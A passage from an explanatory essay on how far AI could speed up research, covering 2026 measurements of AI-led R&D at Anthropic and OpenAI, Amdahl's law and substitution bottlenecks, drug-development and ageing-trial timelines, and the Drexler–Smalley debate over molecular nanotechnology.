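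The evolutionary argument is hard to weigh because it rests on one species, and people also became more capable by passing on what they had learned, which brain size doesn't measure. Modern AI provides some evidence for each side. Language models depend on huge quantities of human writing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, which fits Hanson's view. But a single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and translate poetry, and that generality is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

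The disagreement between the two views matters more for who ends up in control than for when new technologies arrive. If total research effort doubles every few weeks, a cure for ageing comes sooner whether one company or ten thousand do the research.

### Measurements from 2026

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research and development at Anthropic, its developer, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude was at least a collaborator that could do large portions of a task under close direction, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work. About 30,000 AI agents (copies that carry out tasks by themselves) ran on the company's busiest internal platform at any one time.

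Anthropic compiled this index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that there is no standard method for compiling such an index, and that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to judge AI-generated work.

The index also measures a share of the work, which is different from a gain in speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the part that nobody has sped up comes to dominate the total time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where the time people needed to check code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

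OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI very quickly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a company chart in which the daily cost of the median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August, which would be around $150,000 over a working year. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This is faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 25-fold a year, but it can't continue because a share can't exceed 100%. Both OpenAI figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much they discover with it.

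#### Do researchers get more done?

Most of the evidence on output is self-reported. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues collected, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4. People are poor judges of this, and an influential 2025 study of experienced programmers found that the AI tools of the time made them less productive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the size of the sample and the framing of the questions (METR 2026).

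AI systems have improved on tests of particular research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic has also compared its models with its own researchers on decisions about what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues report that models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and that a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time. However, reproducing a finished result is much easier than finding a new one, and the comparison of decisions comes from the company that sells the model.

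#### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a rough test of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Their reasoning runs like this:

1. AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing behind them have also roughly tripled. Tripling the research effort therefore buys a tripling of efficiency.
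2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort in turn, which works out at about 15% more effort per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain were right, and the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

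Small changes to the inputs reverse that conclusion. One recent estimate in the paper is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% per point. And if the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, because earlier models were of little help in research, the recent gain per point would be about 19%. But the 100-fold jump in AI coding at OpenAI suggests research inputs have been growing faster than the test assumes, which would raise the threshold. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

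Some early gains may not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to orchard robots that can reach only the low-hanging fruit. A related limit applies when AI can improve only part of a process. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing, reducing one step's computing to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole.

### Gains that stay inside AI

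Even a strong feedback loop in which AI improves AI might do little for other technologies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI could rapidly get better at improving AI while remaining mediocre at biology or engineering, perhaps for lack of data. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model leaves out this possibility because it treats research effort as a single quantity that can go to any field.

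A narrow system can still achieve a great deal in its own field. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to match one year of its output. The comparison somewhat overstates the program's contribution, because nobody would have paid for experiments on most of those proteins, and the predictions lack details that drug designers need.

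Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in areas where a computer can easily check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a checking program confirms or rejects each step. An AI that searches for such proofs can therefore test its ideas as fast as the computer runs, without a laboratory. No such program exists for a treatment for ageing, which somebody has to take before anyone knows whether it works.

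## How far experiments limit the pace, with medicine as the example

A superintelligence might plan a biology experiment in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow before it could use the result to plan the next one.

Amdahl's law, which also limits what Anthropic gains from Claude, shows how much this waiting matters. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked it out in 1967 for programs in which only some steps can run faster. Applied to research, it is:

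*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that stays slow + remaining share ÷ its own speed-up)*

Suppose a ten-year project consists of three years of experiments and seven years of thinking. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 years, so it goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the thinking takes no time, the experiments still take three years, so the project can go at most 3.3 times as fast. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed.

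Speeding up everything except experiments can accelerate research by at most a factor of 100 in a field where experiments take 1% of the time, and 1.1 where they take 90%. The share of time spent on experiments is hard to measure because researchers also think while experiments run. A team that plans next month's experiment while this month's is running saves no time by planning faster.

### Poor substitutes

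Amdahl's law treats the experiments as fixed, but a laboratory can often trade one input for another, for instance by spending a month on analysis to avoid repeating an expensive test. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this measure to AI research, where the main equipment is computing power. If σ is above 1, plenty of thinking can make up for scarce equipment, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits output.

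The table gives thinking a weight of 70% and equipment 30%, and shows what happens to research output when only the thinking grows.

| Thinking multiplied by | Perfect substitutes | σ = 1 | σ = ½ (same as Amdahl's law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 126 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 16,000 | 3.3 |

In a note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their formula and set σ = 1. They give thinking a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. With these values, scarce equipment slows progress but never caps it, and a century of progress in a decade is still possible. If σ were ½, no amount of extra thinking could raise the rate of progress tenfold without more experiments.

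The evidence on σ conflicts. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* fitted the formula to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers depending on whether it allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, some done by people and some by machines. Machines and other non-labour costs account for about a third of research spending. If that third became infinitely productive, only two-thirds of the work would remain, which would make research 1.5 times as fast. Spending the saved money on the remaining work would make it 1.5 times as fast again, or 2.25 times as fast in total. If AI can do only half of what the non-labour third does, because the rest consists of things like buildings and microscopes,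 research would be 1.44 times as fast.

Research speeds up far more if AI also takes over the tasks that people do now. Jones calculates that infinitely capable machines would make research at most 4 times faster if they took over a quarter of those tasks, and at most 225 times faster if they took over 90%. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do about half of them. He therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and perhaps modest ones in drug development.

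These figures depend on the assumption that spending more money speeds up the work. A laboratory can buy a second microscope, but it can't make cells divide sooner by spending more, so for steps like cell division the first figure of 1.5 is closer than 2.25. Jones took his central value for the strength of bottlenecks from an earlier study, written with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, of how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific fields, and the abilities of machines might combine differently.

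Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find a similar pattern in the whole US economy. They call necessary tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits total output. They estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth in private businesses up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In research, many of the weak links that remain are laboratory tasks.

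### Getting more from the laboratory

MacAskill and Moorhouse already allow a factor of ten for such delays in their estimate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they give several reasons why the delays might not be worse. One is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make a lot of progress even if medicine made none. This supports their estimate for technology as a whole, but it doesn't make any particular cure arrive sooner. Their other reasons concern the experiments themselves.

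If experiments are scarce and AI research labour is abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing and analysing the best experiments. In a small example published in 2020, a robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, mixing up to ten ingredients, while software used each batch of results to choose the next. The search found a catalyst six times as active as the mixture it began with. But chemists had supplied the list of ingredients, and each result came quickly. Careful selection helps less when nobody knows which variables matter, and it doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a year.

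Laboratories can also run more experiments at once. In March 2020 British doctors began RECOVERY, a trial that tested several Covid treatments at the same time in hospitals across the country. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. They learned this quickly because they had to follow each patient for only four weeks.

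Experiments are much harder to run side by side when each depends on the result of the last. If a project needs ten such experiments, each taking a year and having two possible results, a laboratory could finish in one year by running all 1,023 experiments that might be needed. With ten possible results at each step, it would have to run over a billion. Running them all at once wouldn't work if one experiment needs a physical product of the one before, such as a mouse bred from altered parents.

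A good simulation would avoid the wait altogether. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's predictions came close to laboratory accuracy for about two-thirds of the proteins tested. But a cell's behaviour is much harder to predict than a protein's shape. The science writer Niko McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in *E. coli*, the most studied bacterium. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the others seemed entirely normal. McCarty hopes biologists will one day have a "virtual cell" to experiment on, but expects them to need far more data from real cells first.

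*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the stronger claim that most simulations of this kind need far too much computing power, and may always need too much. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample. Biologists had struggled for decades to calculate protein shapes from physics, and AlphaFold avoided most of that calculation by learning from known shapes.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over half a century, so it is the best evidence that AI can make discoveries from old data. Another example is the arthritis drug baricitinib, which researchers at the company BenevolentAI proposed as a Covid treatment in February 2020 after using software to search the medical literature. The drug worked. The search took days, but testing took two years, and US regulators gave the drug full approval for Covid in May 2022. Old data can't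 answer questions that depend on things nobody has measured.

Robots can run experiments around the clock. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside cells, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory then tested. Six rounds of experiments cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. In 2023, materials chemists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the software had misread the measurements and that the laboratory had made no new materials.

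Robots also miss things that people notice. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose group spent six months finding out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. Robots also don't make organisms grow faster. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best and human cells about once a day, and copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. McCarty suggests switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes. That would halve the wait for bacteria to divide, but it wouldn't help anyone who needs to study human cells.

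### Where the years go in developing a drug

Drug development is a long series of such waits. *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical lengths for each stage, starting after researchers have chosen a target in the body, usually a protein.

| Stage | Years | What it mostly waits on |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | thinking and cell tests |
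| Develop the promising ones | 1.5 | thinking, chemistry and cell tests |
| Refine them into one candidate drug | 2 | thinking, chemistry, cell and animal tests |
| Test its safety in animals | 1 | animal biology |
| Phase 1: test safety in a few dozen people | 1.5 | volunteers, after regulators give permission |
| Phase 2: first test of whether it works | 2.5 | patients |
| Phase 3: confirm this in hundreds or thousands | 2.5 | patients |
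| Apply for approval and launch | 1.5 | regulators |

The total is 13.5 years. If AI reduced the time for the first three stages to zero, including their chemistry and cell tests, nine years would remain and the process would be 1.5 times as fast. If regulators also approved every drug on the day they received the results, the process would be 1.8 times as fast.

Better thinking can also prevent failures. Only about a tenth of the drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved, so if AI designed drugs that always worked, the same number of trials would yield about ten times as many medicines. That would be especially valuable because, according to OpenAI, the cost of developing a drug has doubled roughly every nine years. But each medicine would still take as long to reach patients.

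People often confuse these two gains. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that it takes ten years and billions of dollars on average to *design* one drug, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. Those figures are roughly right for the whole process, including trials. Design in the narrower sense takes about four and a half of the 13.5 years. Agrawal and colleagues warn that experiments and clinical trials could limit the gains from tools such as AlphaFold for a long time.

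### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The clearest test so far is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target and another to design the molecule. The company says it had a candidate drug after about 18 months, three years sooner than in the Eli Lilly figures. If everything else took the usual time, that would shorten the whole process from 13.5 years to 10.5.

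Insilico published the results of an early phase 2 trial in 2025. Doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as without it. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. A more precise estimate requires a bigger and longer trial, and there is no obvious way to speed that up with AI.

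Other AI-discovered drugs have had mixed results. In 2024, researchers at the Boston Consulting Group counted the completed trials of such drugs. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, where drugs first have to show that they work, four of ten had succeeded, which is about average. AI may therefore be better at making safe molecules with drug-like properties than at choosing the right target, though ten trials are too few to be sure. The company Recursion used AI image analysis to find a drug for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels, but dropped it in 2025 because early signs of benefit did not last.

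Zasocitinib, a drug for the skin disease psoriasis, went further. Its developers relied heavily on computer simulations that combined physics and machine learning to predict how molecules would bind to their target. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in phase 3 trials. Those trials took about two years, close to the normal time.

### Amodei's compressed century

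The best-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biophysicist. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that could order materials and direct laboratory staff, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that they would do in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have done in 50 to 100. By then, he thought, medicine might prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and double the human lifespan.

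He did not think intelligence could do everything, and listed five things that limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware
- missing data (particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them)
- complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead
- people, with their laws, habits and institutions
- the laws of physics

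Amodei expects these limits to be tightest at first. He thinks all of them except the laws of physics will loosen as AI invents better measuring tools or helps to reform clinical trials.

His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on how discoveries happen. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few people make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that talent matters more than lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

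The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because a cleverer researcher might have done the work in 1990 but would still have had to run the experiments. Biologists didn't show by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and they needed further experiments to find out which parts of the system cut DNA.

Amodei was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. The two views are consistent if every chain of experiments takes some minimum time but a great many chains can run at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a lag of a few years would delay the acceleration without cancelling it.

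#### How long must a trial take?

Amodei thought clinical trials were slow in large part because the drugs were weak. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting an effect that small takes a large study. Trials go faster when a drug works very well. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines after about nine months, and Amodei thought a year from start to finish was realistic for a good drug.

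After he repeated the one-year figure in a later interview, Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Tests on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will help people, and 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Even so, a typical trial enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break bones. Companies have mostly stopped trying to develop osteoporosis drugs, and only two new ones are in late-stage trials.

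Osteoporosis trials are so large partly because a new drug has to beat treatments that already work fairly well. The benefit of a drug that prevented every fracture would be clear sooner and in a smaller trial, which supports Amodei's argument. But regulators would still want to know about side effects that take years to appear, as some did with earlier bone drugs.

Teslo also doubts that AI can design drugs that are almost certain to work without far more data from people. Developers train most of these AI systems on data from cells and animals, which often respond differently from people. The human data would have to come from small early trials, so the pace of those trials would limit how fast AI can learn. According to informal interviews she cites, early trials start about twice as fast in Australia as in the United States, because an ethics committee approves most Australian trials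 and researchers only need to notify the regulator. A change in US law could remove that delay without any AI.

Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* objects more broadly that turning intelligence into discoveries also takes instruments, institutions and real-world data. Amodei includes most of these in his own list of limits, so the disagreement is mainly about how fast those limits will loosen.

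Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complained that he seems to assume, without giving a reason, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei had written in a footnote that AI would probably keep improving itself, but that other limits would matter more. He is right if something like Amdahl's law holds for medicine. An AI that already thinks a hundred times as fast as people gains very little in a drug trial by thinking ten thousand times as fast. A much smarter AI might still gain a lot if it found a way to do without the trial.

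### Why a trial of longer life is slow

Ageing is the hardest case because the result that matters, a longer life, takes a lifetime to observe. The forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* points out that there is no fast way to learn what a treatment does to the human body over the long term.

How long a trial would take depends on what the drug does. The table describes an imaginary trial in which 5,000 people take a drug and 5,000 don't. It assumes that 2% of 70-year-olds and 0.2% of 40-year-olds die each year, and that the risk of death doubles with every eight years of ageing. A result counts as clear if chance alone would produce a gap this large between the groups in only about one in a thousand trials.

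| Effect of the drug | Age at start | Deaths in first year, untreated and treated | Time until the result is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the death rate at once | 70 | 104 and 52 | 8 months |
| Cuts the death rate by a fifth at once | 70 | 104 and 84 | 4 years |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 70 | 104 and 102 | 7 years |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 40 | 10 and 10 | 13 years |

A trial could therefore show within a year that a drug quickly repaired old bodies. It would take longer to show that a drug slowed ageing, however well the drug worked, because people who have aged six months instead of twelve are almost as likely to die. These times exclude recruitment and any earlier drugs that failed. If researchers needed three attempts at the drug in the third row, using the results of each to improve the next, the trials alone would take 21 years.

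Even a clear result would show only that fewer people had died so far. Confirming that a 40-year-old will live to 150 would take another 110 years. Amodei concedes in a note that medicine might double the human lifespan within his timeframe of five to ten years without anyone being able to tell.

Clinical trials can save some time by counting illnesses as well as deaths. American researchers have proposed a trial called TAME, which would give metformin, a common diabetes drug, to people aged 65 to 79 and count new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia along with deaths. It would involve about 3,000 people and still take six years. The researchers have been trying to fund it for about a decade. Funding is hard to find partly because metformin is old and cheap, so no company can expect to make much profit from it.

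A much faster trial would need a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the final outcome. For HIV drugs, regulators accept the amount of virus in the blood, which can fall within weeks, so companies don't have to wait for patients to become ill or die. Amodei thinks a reliable marker like this may be the most important thing missing from research on ageing. Candidates include "epigenetic clocks", which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA, but no regulator accepts any of them as proof that a drug slows ageing.

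Regulators have good reason for caution, because a drug can improve a marker without improving health. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, the drugs made heartbeats more regular, but more than twice as many patients died as on the placebo. An epigenetic clock could mislead in the same way if a drug changed the marks on DNA that the clock reads without otherwise changing the ageing body.

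To validate a marker, researchers have to show that when a treatment improves it, patients later do better. For bone density in osteoporosis, that took 12 years. Teslo attributes the delay mainly to scattered data, poor funding and an opaque approval process rather than to difficult science, and AI might help with the scattered data. But the osteoporosis researchers could draw on dozens of completed trials of drugs that worked. No such trials exist for ageing, so researchers must first find a drug that slows it in people and follow those people for years. Mice could provide an earlier hint because they live only two or three years, and the drug rapamycin has lengthened their lives by up to about a quarter in careful tests. But only a human trial can show whether a marker that works for rapamycin in mice also works for a different drug in people.

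## Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would use machines to build things by placing molecules or atoms at chosen positions. Nobody has built such a manufacturing system, and scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone could. In 2003 Bostrom presented the other technologies on his list as applications of molecular nanotechnology. Fast thinkers might do better at molecular nanotechnology than at developing drugs against ageing, because the chemistry is quick to test. Two molecules that meet in the right way can bond in about a trillionth of a second, while a trial of a drug against ageing has to wait for people to grow old.

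### Building by guided reactions

Chemists normally mix substances in a liquid or gas and let the molecules collide at random. They can choose the ingredients, temperature and pressure, but not which molecules collide or from which side. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on a half-finished object and press it there until a bond forms. Many such steps would build the object to an exact plan.

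Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from the ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells that makes proteins by joining amino acids one at a time in a set order. He argued that once people could design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms precisely. That machinery could then build devices that no cell can make.

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised the idea of the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, compares it to an industrial robot that controls when and where each reaction happens. Assemblers could build more assemblers. Drexler expected them to build things without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open the solar system to colonists, as Baum (2003) recounts in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular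 assemblers'*. He also warned that self-replicating machines could threaten all life on Earth.

In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into tiny parts, and conveyors would carry these to larger devices, which would join them into larger parts, until the product was big enough to hold. Computers would direct the work. The factory could make another factory, but it would not need free-roaming assemblers that find their own fuel.

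Freitas and Merkle later started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that hoped to build one. The factory would run on electricity and simple gases such as propane or acetylene. Its products would be made of "diamondoid", by which the group meant diamond and similarly stiff materials.

### Why smaller machines work faster

If two robot arms' tips move at the same speed, the smaller arm can handle its own mass faster because its tip has less distance to travel. At one metre a second, a metre-long arm takes about a second to cross its workspace, and an arm a millionth as long takes about a millionth of a second. If each arm moves a thousandth of its own mass per trip, the large one takes about 17 minutes to move its own mass, and the small one takes about a millisecond. Drexler made the same argument in the exchange that Baum introduced, saying that shrinking a factory's moving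 parts by a factor of a million makes each kilogram of machinery a million times as productive.

Friction and waste heat would make a real factory slower than this. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Ben Snodin (2022) set a much lower bar for a system that would matter economically. It would have to make its own weight in products every three days, for no more than $1,000 a kilogram. Even at that pace, a one-kilogram factory that made only copies of itself would become 1,000 tonnes of factories in two months.

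### How far heat moves the tool

Heat makes every atom jiggle, including those in the arm that holds the tool. The typical error in the tool's position is:

*typical error = √(kT ÷ stiffness)*

Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, *kT* is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Stiffness is how hard the tool resists a sideways push, in newtons per metre. At 10 N/m, the typical error is 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so this error is roughly an eighth of a bond length.

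Occasionally the error is much larger. The table assumes that a placement fails if the tool strays by more than half a bond length in a given direction.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical error at room temperature (nm) | Placements that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 11 million |
| 40 | 0.010 | 1 in 27 trillion |

Small gains in stiffness make a very large difference. This is the main reason researchers wanted to build with diamond, which is hundreds of times stiffer than a typical protein. Cooling also helps. At 4 K (4 degrees above absolute zero), a tool with a stiffness of 10 N/m has a typical error of only 0.002 nanometres.

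Heat therefore doesn't rule out the idea. But a molecule in exactly the right place may still react in the wrong way, and this became the hardest problem in Drexler's dispute with Richard Smalley.

### Drexler and Smalley

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He said *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. But by 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible, and he worried that talk of their dangers would weaken public support for the field. In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between Smalley and Drexler, with an introduction by Baum.

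Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines would hold whole molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered that controlling a molecule would take even more fingers, because it has several atoms. Drexler had the stronger argument, because the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, as he pointed out, and a ribosome makes proteins without gripping each atom separately.

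Smalley also objected to Drexler's mention of enzymes. Enzymes work only in water, he said, and nobody can make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology with water present. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and other atoms on the tool could reproduce some of the effects of water. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. A factory could deal with damage by having spare devices, as other complicated systems do.

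Smalley was wrong that enzymes need to be surrounded by water, since chemists had been using some of them in almost dry solvents since the 1980s. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Drexler was not a neutral judge, as he had co-founded the institute.

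Smalley's best objection was that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way its operator wants. The atoms have to follow one particular path among many, and he thought only something very like an enzyme could guide them along it. Drexler answered that the operator could choose different molecules, a different angle or a different product. He added that machines could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. He calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley replied that the list of reactions that would work this way was probably "very, very short".

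Only experiments could show how long the list was, and in 2003 there were hardly any.

### The 2006 review

In his letters, Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. The US Congress ordered a narrower one, on whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture things. In self-assembly, molecules move at random until they fit together. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) also covered more ambitious manufacturing systems.

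It found self-assembly feasible for materials and fairly simple devices. Complicated products are harder because simple self-assembly can't correct errors. If one part in 10,000 is misplaced, a device with 1,000 parts comes out right 90% of the time, but one with 100,000 parts does so only about once in 22,000 attempts.

The committee said that the technical arguments about systems like Drexler's used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build. It concluded that the systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A structure may be stable in a computer model even if nobody knows how to make it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 plans for space travel by rocket, which came 54 years before the first satellite, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

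The committee recommended funding researchers who could test the models experimentally. Drexler's allies responded fairly favorably. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called the report "quite good" compared with earlier ones from Washington.

### What people have built

People have been moving single atoms for more than 35 years. They use a scanning probe microscope, which has a needle so sharp that a single atom can form its tip. In 1989 physicists at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The atoms sat loosely on very cold metal, so they were fairly easy to push. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with an electric current. According to the National Research Council, Australian researchers later used this method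 to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

Diamond has been much harder to work with. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reports that nearly everyone in the Nanofactory Collaboration worked on theory. The only experimental team was that of the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that after ten months of trying to work on diamond, his team had only a few blurred images of its surface. The needle often loses its sharp tip. On silicon, a researcher can restore the tip by pressing it into the surface, but on diamond the needle has to be moved to a piece of metal for repair and then back again. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny switch that the needle could flip by force alone.

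Researchers who build with biological molecules have made more varied structures. They can fold strands of DNA into boxes and other shapes, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. titotal also describes a British team's molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it across and puts it down. Changes in acidity drive the arm, so it needs no needle.

Protein design, the starting point of Drexler's 1981 plan, has gone very well. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes it had designed from scratch to carry out a multistep reaction. The next stage has not gone as well. When Snodin reviewed the field in 2022, nobody had used a protein structure to hold parts in position for assembly.

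#### Tools made of single molecules

The best evidence on Smalley's main objection comes from experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) reported the experiments, and Freitas and Merkle are among its authors.

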